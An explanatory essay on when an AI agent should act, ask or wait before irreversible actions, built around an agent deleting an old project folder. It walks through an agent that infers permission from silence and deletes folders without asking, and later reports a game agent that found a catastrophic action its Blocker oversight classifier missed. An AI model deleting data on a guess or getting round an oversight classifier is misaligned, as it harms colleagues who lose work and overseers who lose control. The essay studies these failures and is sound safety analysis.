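Suppose the agent deletes an old project folder and nobody complains. This is some evidence that deleting such folders is acceptable. We can calculate how strong that evidence is with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Say the agent starts with a 20% probability that the company forbids these deletions. If they are forbidden, there is a 30% chance that someone notices and objects, and so a 70% chance of silence. If they are allowed, nobody objects. The probability that they are forbidden, given one silent trial, is then

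(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 15%.

One silent trial lowers the estimated chance that the company forbids the deletion only from 20% to 15%. Each further silent trial multiplies the 0.2 in the calculation by another 0.7, and after five trials the estimate is about 4%. By then the agent has deleted five folders. If the company does forbid it, the agent has broken the rule five times, and there was a 17% chance that all five deletions would draw no objection.

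An objection would be much stronger evidence. Even if colleagues mistakenly objected to 5% of permitted deletions, one objection would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. The agent therefore learns most from a trial that goes wrong, but by then it has already deleted the folder.

The figure of 4% also assumes that each trial has an independent chance of being discovered. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that anyone looks at the deletion log, and that whoever looks would object to every forbidden deletion. If one deletion draws no objection, the most likely explanation is that nobody is looking, and the estimate stays at 15% however many more folders the agent deletes without objection.

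Late objections weaken the evidence further. The administrators who switched off unknown servers sometimes waited a month for a complaint. If half of all objections arrive after the agent has drawn its conclusion, the chance of hearing one in time falls from 30% to 15%. Five silent trials then lower the estimate only to about 10%.

Uneven enforcement is harder to allow for. If a rule protects all project folders, but people object only when they lose files from a current project, an agent that deletes five archived folders and hears no objection may conclude that there is no rule. The next folder it deletes could hold this week's footage. The coordinator could make the same mistake if she left out several leave requests that affected no clients.

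Some people harmed by an action cannot object to it. A job applicant whose CV disappears from a shared folder will probably never find out, and a freelancer who has left the company has no access to check. If nobody harmed can report it, the chance of an objection is close to zero, and the estimate stays at 20% after any number of trials. Colleagues inside the company may be only slightly more able to object. Kanchi points out that the log records an agent's interference as one of the agent's own approved actions, so a team that misses a deadline may not connect the delay to the interference.

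The calculation also doesn't distinguish between what the video team forbids and what the manager forbids. Silence from the video team is mainly evidence of what that team accepts. The manager may have wanted only a list of old folders, and may not have noticed the deletion. The manager's silence would be stronger evidence if the manager had read a report of the deletion that day.

### Losing the answer between sessions

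A new employee who gets a sharp rebuke for deleting a folder will probably remember it for years. An agent without lasting memory loses what it has learned when the session ends and starts the next one from the same instructions. If the rebuke comes the next morning, the agent that deleted the folder may no longer be running.

An agent that makes one silent trial in each of five sessions begins every session at 20% and ends it at 15%. It never reaches 4%, but the company has still had five possible violations. A company that runs forty copies of the agent could have forty first trials in one morning.

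*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites research showing that coding agents lose track of a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes.

Giving the agent a memory helps only somewhat. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected real cases in which users had corrected coding agents, and made 19 new tasks in which the same corrections applied. With no record of the corrections, six models followed the users' preferences 31.6% of the time on average. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, the average rose to 42.5%. It reached only 55.0% when the instructions for each task included all the rules. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to follow it.

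Zhou and colleagues did better by turning each correction into a rule with a stated scope and, where possible, checking the agent's work against it. This raised compliance to 70.1%, but a user would still have to repeat nearly a third of the corrections. Most of these preferences were about things like style and tidying up, so the figures may not apply to rules about what an agent may delete.

Memory can also lose details. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, GLM-4.6 completed 61% of its tasks with its full history in view but 39% with the memory system Mem0, and its quiz score fell from 52% to 46%. Results for other memory systems and models were mixed. Condensing a long history into short notes probably drops small facts that matter later.

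Results are more encouraging when the agent stores a specific lesson from a specific mistake. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed 185 earlier mistakes through repeated attempts at the same tasks. Of the tasks that an ordinary agent then got right once, it kept getting only 42.9% right through the third attempt. With stored lessons, the figure was 67.3%. These were errors in doing a task, though, and the agent could usually find out that it had failed.

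A stored lesson can also be wrong. An agent that recorded "deleting old folders is fine" after one trial that drew no response would follow that rule in every later session, despite a 15% doubt about it. Zhou and colleagues' system avoids this particular mistake because it bases each rule on something the user wrote.

### Which questions the environment can answer

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted what agents did not know while handling simulated shop and airline requests. Of 19,022 steps, 89.1% concerned facts the agent could look up and 10.9% concerned something only the user knew. If a customer asks for a later flight, the agent can find the ticket number and the available flights, but it has to ask the customer what "later" means.

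Their method has the agent generate several readings of the request and predict its next action under each. If different readings lead to different actions, the agent should ask the user. If the readings agree but the agent is still unsure what to do under each, it should check the system. Formally, the total uncertainty about the next action is the disagreement between readings plus the average uncertainty within a reading.

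Suppose an agent is told to free some space and finds an old folder that doesn't hold temporary files. If the instruction covers only temporary files, the agent should leave the folder alone. If it covers anything old, the agent should delete it. When both readings are equally likely, the agent has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss, and all of it is about which reading is right. Looking at the folder again won't reduce it. Now suppose that under both readings the agent should delete the folder only if a backup exists, and that there is an even chance of a backup. The agent again has one bit of uncertainty, but it can remove this uncertainty by looking for the backup.

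With small models, this approach completed 28.17% of tasks, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The 89.1% to 10.9% split probably would not hold in an office. Airline rules are written down, so the agent can look up what it may do, and usually only one customer is involved.

Authority needs its own category, and Li and colleagues also treat it separately. If a policy requires the user to confirm an action, the agent has to ask even when it has no doubt about what to do. The questions about the folder divide roughly as follows.

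| What the agent does not know | Where it can find out |
|---|---|
| How big the folder is, and when someone last changed it | The file system |
| Whether a backup exists | The backup records, or whoever runs the backups |
| Whether its credential allows deletion | The permission settings, or a test on a file of its own |
| Whether a written rule covers old folders | The company's documents, if they are up to date |
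| Whether "free some space" included project folders | The manager |
| Whether it may delete this folder | The manager, or someone else with authority over the folder |
| Whether the video team still needs the footage | The video team |

The agent can sometimes find a wish or an approval in writing, such as an old message in which the manager told someone to delete unused installers. The manager has already given an answer in that case, but the agent has to check what that answer covered. Approval to delete installers in March does not extend to a folder of raw footage in October, even if the same command would remove both.

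## Calculating whether to try, ask or wait

Asking the manager takes a few minutes, while deleting the wrong folder could destroy the video team's footage. An agent that can roughly estimate the probability and size of that harm can weigh it against the time spent asking. The figures below for the folder are illustrative, and amounts are in dollars.

### Trying or asking

The comparison needs six quantities:

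- q is the chance that the deletion is unwanted.
- L is the loss if it is.
- r is the share of that loss that somebody can restore.
- R is the cost of restoring it.
- a is the cost of asking.
- e is the chance that the answer fails to stop an unwanted deletion.

If the agent simply deletes the folder, the expected cost, meaning the average over many similar cases, is

q[(1 − r)L + R]

If the agent asks first, the expected cost is a plus e times that amount, because an unwanted deletion that gets past the question does the same damage as before. So asking is cheaper when

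a < (1 − e) × q[(1 − r)L + R]

Suppose that there is a 5% chance the video team needs the footage, that reshooting it would cost 20,000, and that the manager's time to answer is worth 10.

| Situation | Expected cost of trying | Expected cost of asking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, and the manager always catches a mistake | 1,000 | 10 | Ask |
| No backup, and the manager misses nine mistakes in ten | 1,000 | 910 | Ask |
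| Full backup, which costs 50 to restore | 2.50 | 10 | Try |
| The same backup, but it fails one time in a hundred | 12.50 | 10 | Ask |

With an inattentive manager, asking first still has a lower expected loss than trying, but the difference falls from 990 to 90. The agent can also leave the folder alone, which is the best choice if the freed space is worth only 100. A "yes" from this manager lowers the chance that the deletion is unwanted only from 5% to about 4.5%, so deleting the folder would still carry an expected loss of about 900.

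The last two rows show that a 1% chance of the backup failing is enough to make asking the better choice, so the agent should check the backup before relying on it.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the simplest version of this rule, in which the person always answers correctly and nobody can repair a mistake. The agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). For the folder without a backup, the agent would have to be 99.95% sure (1 − 10/20,000). With a reliable backup, an error costs only 50, so 80% is enough.

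The person or system the agent asks can also make things worse. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that can hand a problem over to a stronger model, which is sometimes wrong. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, an agent that is 95% sure of its own answer should keep the problem, even if handing it over carries no penalty. The inattentive manager does not add errors in this way, because approving everything does not turn a good deletion into a bad one.

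### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much an answer improves the decision on average. Asking has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

In the first row of the table, deleting the folder without asking is worth 100 − 1,000, or −900, so a sensible agent that couldn't ask would leave it alone and gain nothing. A reliable answer gives the agent a 95% chance of gaining 100, which is worth 95, or 85 after subtracting 10 for asking. The saving of 990 applies only to an agent that would otherwise have deleted the folder.

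Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make this calculation during a task. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates the answers to several questions and estimates how much each question would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question, and otherwise it acts.

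The tests included guessing an animal, worth 1 point if correct, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10. Across these and two other tasks, choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a set level. This works less well when the stakes vary, because a wrong diagnosis matters more than a wrong animal guess made with the same confidence.

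Sometimes the user can correct the agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When corrections were available in a question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, while the other methods needed more. This resembles the folder with a full backup, since fixing a wrong answer in a conversation takes little more than another message.

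In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models did not judge well by themselves how much to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

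Agents are also poor at telling which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. A program calculated which of these facts would change the best plan. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline did not. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not.

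The same study suggests that e can be high even when people are paying attention. In 43% of their replies to an agent's wrong plan, human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. If the manager's answer about the folder failed 43% of the time, asking would cost 440 instead of 10. But an agent can follow up an incomplete reply, so the final failure rate should be lower. Both Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users, so asking may have looked more useful in their tests than it would be in an office.

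### When waiting beats acting

Now suppose the chance of an unwanted deletion is only 0.1%, there is still no backup, and the freed space is worth 100. Deleting the folder now is worth 100 − 0.001 × 20,000 = 80, which seems like a good reason to go ahead.

But the agent could also post a notice and wait a week. Suppose the delay subtracts 5 from the payoff and is certain to reveal whether anyone needs the folder. There is a 99.9% chance that nobody does, in which case the agent deletes it and gains 100. Waiting is therefore worth 99.90 − 5, or 94.90. Asking a reliable manager, which subtracts 10, would be worth 89.90. Both are better than deleting the folder at once, even though that also has a positive expected value.

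Economists worked out this argument by considering land development that cannot be reversed, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and an article by Claude Henry from the same year.

In the forest example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a government can turn a forest into farmland now or keep it until it learns what the forest is worth. Farming it later yields 140, while keeping it yields 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If the government clears the forest now, it can't choose the better option once it knows the forest's value.

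Quasi-option value is the value of what the decision-maker learns by waiting. For the folder it is 19.90, because a week's delay that revealed nothing would leave the deletion worth 75 instead of 94.90. After the cost of the delay is subtracted, waiting is worth 14.90 more than acting now, and some authors, including the OECD, call this net figure the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the value of learning is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk, so an agent that cares only about average outcomes should still count it.

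Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the matching rule for investment, that a business should commit only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring. By this rule, the agent should delete the folder at once if a week's delay costs more than 19.90, which could happen if the drive is about to fill up and stop everyone from saving their work.

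Waiting is useful only if the agent is likely enough to learn something from it. If the notice has only a 30% chance of reaching the person who needs the folder, waiting is worth about 81, barely more than deleting the folder now. If the chance is below about 25%, deleting now is better than waiting, though asking the manager could still be better than both.

### Using one case to learn about the next

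A trial is more attractive if its result also shows what to do in later cases. Suppose the drive holds twenty similar folders, all with full backups, and there is a 5% chance that the company wants to keep all of them. Each wrongly deleted folder costs 50 to restore. Deleting all twenty at once has an expected cost of 50, while asking the manager one general question costs 10.

The agent could instead delete one folder and see whether anyone objects. If someone always objects to an unwanted deletion, this costs 2.50 and settles the other nineteen cases. If each unwanted deletion has a 30% chance of drawing an objection before the next one, the agent will delete an average of 3.3 unwanted folders before it finds out, and the expected cost rises to about 8.30. With a 15% chance, the cost is about 16, so asking the general question is cheaper.

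Without backups, the first trial alone has an expected loss of 1,000. That is more than the trial could save by avoiding questions, since asking about each of the twenty folders separately would total only 200.

### The same trial in thousands of companies

Suppose copies of one agent find a folder like this in 10,000 companies, none of which has a backup, and delete it every time without asking. If each deletion has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the expected result is ten unwanted deletions and a total loss of 200,000, compared with 100,000 for asking every time. The expected loss from trying is twice that from asking, just as in a single company, where the figures are 20 and 10.

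But a mistake that looks unlikely to each company is now almost certain to happen somewhere. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for this risk, which is 1 minus the product of the chances that each case goes well. If each of 10,000 deletions has an independent 0.1% chance of being unwanted, the chance of at least one unwanted deletion is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A small test could easily miss the problem, since a developer who ran 1,000 such deletions would have a 37% chance of seeing no mistake.

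Copies of the same model may not make independent mistakes, however. In the extreme case, they might all share one false belief, such as that folders with a certain ending in their names are temporary. There would then be a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 companies lose their footage, at a cost of 200 million, and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected loss is still 200,000, but the worst case is far more serious.

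Some evidence suggests that copies share many of their mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.68 between agents built on the same model, which makes ten of them worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents helps so little because averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones, as Ross, So and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. With a correlation of 0.68, even ten thousand copies would be worth only about 1.5 independent forecasters.

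Ross and colleagues also compared seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable models behaved more alike, so using several suppliers may not solve the problem. These studies concern forecasting and trading, and the correlation could be higher or lower for deletions. Asking 10,000 managers brings in knowledge the copies lack, which is another reason to ask when every copy would run the same trial.

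### When the figures are wrong

The calculation depends most on q, and agents are bad at estimating their chance of being wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether finished coding work was correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of the work succeeded. When the models were told to look for bugs first, the share of failed work they confidently judged correct fell from 72% to 45%. Newer models have replaced all three, and judging code is different from judging permission, but the folder calculation leaves little room for error. An agent that estimates q at 0.04% when it is really 5% will calculate an expected loss of 8 and go ahead, although the true expected loss is 1,000.

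DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models also differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or pass it to a human. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so only above about 91%. When the researchers stated that an error was four times as bad as asking, which makes 75% the right threshold, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%. It reached 87% when the model also did more reasoning.

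A small model trained to write out the calculation chose correctly every time, apart from one borderline case. When it wasn't given the accuracy, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. So agents can learn the arithmetic fairly easily, but somebody still has to supply a good estimate of q.

L is also hard to estimate because rare large losses can dominate the average. Suppose 99 of every 100 unwanted deletions cause a loss of 100 each and the other causes a loss of 2 million. The average loss is about 20,000, but after seeing 50 such deletions, an agent has a 61% chance of having seen only small losses. In that case, it would estimate L at 100 and the expected loss from trying at 5, so it would not ask.

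*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes that an agent act only if both the expected loss and the probability of a large loss are low enough. A 20% chance of losing 100 and a 0.1% chance of losing 20,000 have the same expected loss, but the second could fail the limit on large losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule that agents ask before every irreversible action, regardless of the calculation. The agent will ask some unnecessary questions, but it doesn't have to estimate q or L, only recognise which actions are irreversible.

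The calculation can also leave out people who would bear the loss. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count only the costs to the person who delegated the task. If the manager's department would bear just 40 of the 20,000 loss, trying appears to cost 2 and the agent goes ahead, while the video team faces an expected loss of nearly 1,000. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* describes the same problem in environmental economics, where private investors build more than is best for society because some of the damage falls on others. Asking the manager may not help, since the manager may also consider only the department's 40. The agent has to include the video team's loss in L, and the video team is also the most likely to know whether the footage is still needed.

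## Learning when some mistakes cannot be repaired

Average loss is a poor guide when a single loss could end the work, because no later gains can make up for it. An agent that runs a 1% risk of such a loss on every job has about a 63% chance of at least one within 100 jobs. Organisation theorists have long disagreed about whether people should learn by trial when some errors are that serious. Computer scientists have since proved some results about what a learner can and cannot guarantee when such errors are possible.

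### The case for small failures

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks can make life safer. The economist David Pearce favoured "trial without error", a standard under which nobody could introduce a technology before solving the problems it would create. Wildavsky opposed this standard and thought that people should accept small dangers to discover and reduce big ones. He called this strategy resilience, meaning that people learn from errors how to recover in better shape.

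Caution has its own dangers in this view. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political and social thought, gives one of Wildavsky's examples. If a government bans a chemical with very low toxicity and a long record of use, people may replace it with one they know much less about. Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky wrote in a letter titled *Trial Without Error* (1979) that the accident had not refuted the idea that taking no risk is the highest risk of all.

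The management researcher Sim Sitkin applied similar reasoning to individual organisations in *Learning Through Failure* (1992), which recommends a "strategy of small losses". According to ATD, an association for workplace trainers, Sitkin saw that most organisations try to remove failure from their processes and so miss chances to find weaknesses while failures are still small. For example, a company that never needs to restore a deleted file may not learn that its backups are broken until it loses something important.

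Sitkin did not think that every failure is useful. Psych Safety, a website about workplace culture, lists five criteria for an "intelligent" failure:

- It results from a carefully planned action.
- Its outcome was genuinely uncertain.
- It is modest in scale.
- People respond to it quickly.
- It happens in an area familiar enough for them to learn from it.

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, gives a shorter list on the management website Corporate Rebels. She counts a failure as intelligent if it is as small as possible and happens in new territory, in pursuit of a goal, and with a hypothesis behind it. She values such failures because they provide information that people could not have got any other way. A trial can meet both her "new territory" condition and Sitkin's "familiar enough" condition if nobody knows the answer yet but the people involved know enough to interpret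 the result.

Permanently deleting the unlabelled folder to see who complains would fail most of these tests. The loss might be 20,000, the objection might come a month late, and the manager or the video team could have answered the question. Restoring one unimportant file from the backup as a trial would do much better.

### Organisations that cannot afford the error

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini made the opposing case in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), which draws on studies of air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. One error there can kill many people and leave the organisation unable to continue, so the harm outweighs anything people could learn from it. An air traffic controller cannot find the smallest safe distance between two aircraft by letting them fly closer and closer.

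Such organisations have to learn in other ways. Weick (1987), in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, uses examples from air traffic control and NASA to argue that the people who run a complex system need an understanding that matches its complexity. He recommends better communication between individuals and sensible delegation of responsibility. This partly supports asking first, since colleagues may know more together than any one of them does.

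Even so, people in dangerous jobs sometimes have to act before they understand. Weick elsewhere imagines a control room operator facing a gas leak. Under the company's procedure, the situation is supposed to determine the appropriate action. Weick argues that people often do not know what action is appropriate until they do something and see what happens.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. The high-reliability case gives no reason to ignore small problems. The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* draws on Sitkin's work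 to argue that organisations that pay more attention to minor problems are more likely to prevent serious ones, particularly when one task depends on another. Both sides can therefore accept a loss that is small, contained and informative.

They differ most when nobody knows in advance how large the loss could be. Wildavsky replies that forbidding the trial also causes unknown losses. His reply is good when a ban would leave everyone ignorant, as with a new chemical, but weaker when someone nearby already knows the answer, as with the folder.

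### Two identical doors

In the theory of learning agents, a trap is a state from which the agent cannot return. Suppose an agent stands in front of two identical doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 point at every step forever, and the other to a room where it earns nothing forever. The agent has no information about which door is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

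Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability p and the right door otherwise. It enters the trap with probability p if the left door is fatal, and with probability 1 − p if the right door is. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Whatever rule the agent follows, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of entering the trap in one of the two arrangements of the doors.

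More computing power would not help, because the two arrangements look the same until the agent opens a door, and by then it is too late to use what it has learned. The agent could leave both doors closed, but then it would give up the good room. It needs outside information, such as a label on a door or a person who has been inside.

### Why the usual guarantees assume recovery

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. Researchers often measure its performance by regret, the difference between the reward the agent earned and the reward a good policy would have earned. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. If regret is about the square root of T, the agent falls about 100 points short over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 points per step. Over a million steps it falls about 1,000 points short,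 or 0.001 points per step.

This guarantee lets the agent try everything, because early mistakes become negligible on average. This reasoning fails if there is a trap, because an agent that opens the fatal door first loses almost a full point at every step, however long it continues.

Researchers have usually avoided the problem by assuming that the agent can recover. Some return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, as when a test environment resets after each run. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with what was possible in the states it reached. By that measure, an agent in the fatal room performs perfectly, because no action there would earn more. None of these approaches suits a live system in which a deleted folder cannot be restored.

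### Adding someone to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake, and give it a mentor. At each step the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation, and the agent does it. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step is the product of all the payoffs. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

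Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

R = ∏ μ(x, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(x, agent's action)

The aim is that, as T grows, R and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both approach zero. The agent should become about as safe as the mentor and need the mentor less and less.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to situations it has not asked about. The researchers assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the agent is in situation x and follows the advice for situation x′ instead of the advice for x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

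Their first result (Theorem 4.1) is that even with a mentor and local generalization, any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. This means that in some environments the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent almost never asks. It guesses wrongly about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a chance of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and is never more than 1 in 20,000. After half a million wrong guesses, the agent has only about a four-in-a-million chance of having avoided catastrophe.

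The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Formally, the family must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of decisions the family can fit. The algorithm then works as follows:

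1. It gives a weight to each of a set of candidate policies.
2. At random moments it asks the mentor, and lowers the weight of candidates that would have chosen differently.
3. At other times it picks a candidate, favouring those with more weight, and looks up what that candidate would do.
4. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks, follows the answer and records it.

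The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation (Theorem 5.2).

An agent could be safe under this definition and do nothing useful. The 2025 paper therefore also requires the agent to earn reward, in a world where each action affects the next state and nobody resets the agent. Regret now compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor, so an agent in the fatal room scores badly if the mentor would have chosen the other door. Local generalization now has to apply to where an action leads.

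Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Roughly, if the agent's extra risk over a run of T steps is δ, it loses at most about δ × T in reward, so its average loss per step shrinks to zero as δ does. In Theorem 10, their final result, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms.

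The table shows what the two formulas for questions give for a million steps.

| Features describing a situation | Avoiding catastrophe only (2024) | Earning reward as well (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

The later analysis is tighter, so its figures are lower even though the task is harder. These figures are upper limits with the constants removed, so a real agent might ask far fewer questions. But the guarantee takes effect slowly. To halve the limit on the agent's rate of asking, the run must be 16 times as long with one feature and about four million times as long with ten.

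The researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgment, so if the mentor would have deleted the footage, the agent may delete it too.

### Assuming the worst until someone shows otherwise

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, took an approach that does not rely on similar situations. Their agent starts with a finite or infinite list of possible worlds and gives each one a probability that it updates with experience. It has a similar list of ways the mentor might behave. The proofs require the true world and the mentor's true behavior to be on these lists.

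At each step, the agent selects the most probable worlds until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across those worlds. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because the agent then also considers less likely worlds.

Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new. To decide whether to ask a mentor, the agent picks one possible world and one possible mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands the decision to the real mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every plan it has could turn out to be worthless.

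Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor (Corollary 6) and that its probability of asking approaches zero (Corollary 7). In symbols, with V for the expected value of a policy and θ for the probability of asking at step t, the results hold with probability 1:

lim inf (V of agent − V of mentor) ≥ 0, and θ → 0 as t → ∞

The theorem does not specify how often the agent asks questions, and this makes a large practical difference. A probability of asking at step t of either 1/t or 1/√t would satisfy the theorem, but the agent would ask about 14 questions in its first million steps with the first and about 2,000 with the second.

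Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E in a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to a world in which E ends all reward forever (Theorem 11). As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against that world compared with the true one. A pessimistic enough agent therefore keeps taking it seriously, and avoids E or leaves the decision to the mentor. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 99%.

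The main attraction of this result is that nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. But the theorem protects against an event only until it first happens. If the manager has deleted one old project folder, the theorem no longer covers the agent deleting project folders in general. Deleting a specific other folder would still be new, but a narrower event may start with a smaller w, and the agent would then need to be even more pessimistic.

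The agent is also idealised, and no computer could run it with a realistic list of worlds. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps make ordinary limits on regret impossible in general environments, so their performance results apply only in the long run.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), which predates these theorems, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried a more direct method with simple video games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of the training.

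The researchers defined a catastrophe differently for each game. In Pong, the agent caused one by moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders by shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner by losing a life on the first level. An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

With the Blocker, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not eliminate them. An earlier version of the Blocker had done worse. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and score more points, and after 16 million frames the agent found a way to die that the Blocker did not recognise, in the top corner of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, which cut the death rate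 by a factor of 20.

Agents that received large penalties but were free to continue never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the agent forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone as it kept training. It then had to enter the zone again to relearn it.

The method needed a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as the time to judge one frame, times the number of frames per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. If the agent had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames from the start, the training would have taken 110 days of human time. A safer agent therefore takes longer to oversee, because it makes fewer mistakes for the Blocker to learn from.

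The games were also favourable because a person could see each catastrophe coming and prevent it at the last moment. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. That is a reason to have the mentor choose the action instead of only watching for bad ones.

### From robots to language-model agents

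Later work has mostly tried to reduce the human's workload. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes similar research in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained agents in simulated control tasks to detect and avoid states they could not leave by themselves, and to ask for help if they entered one. Their example is a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. This is milder than a true trap because a person can put the object back.

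In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last safeguard. This arrangement needs less human attention, but the second agent has to learn too and may meet situations it does not recognise.

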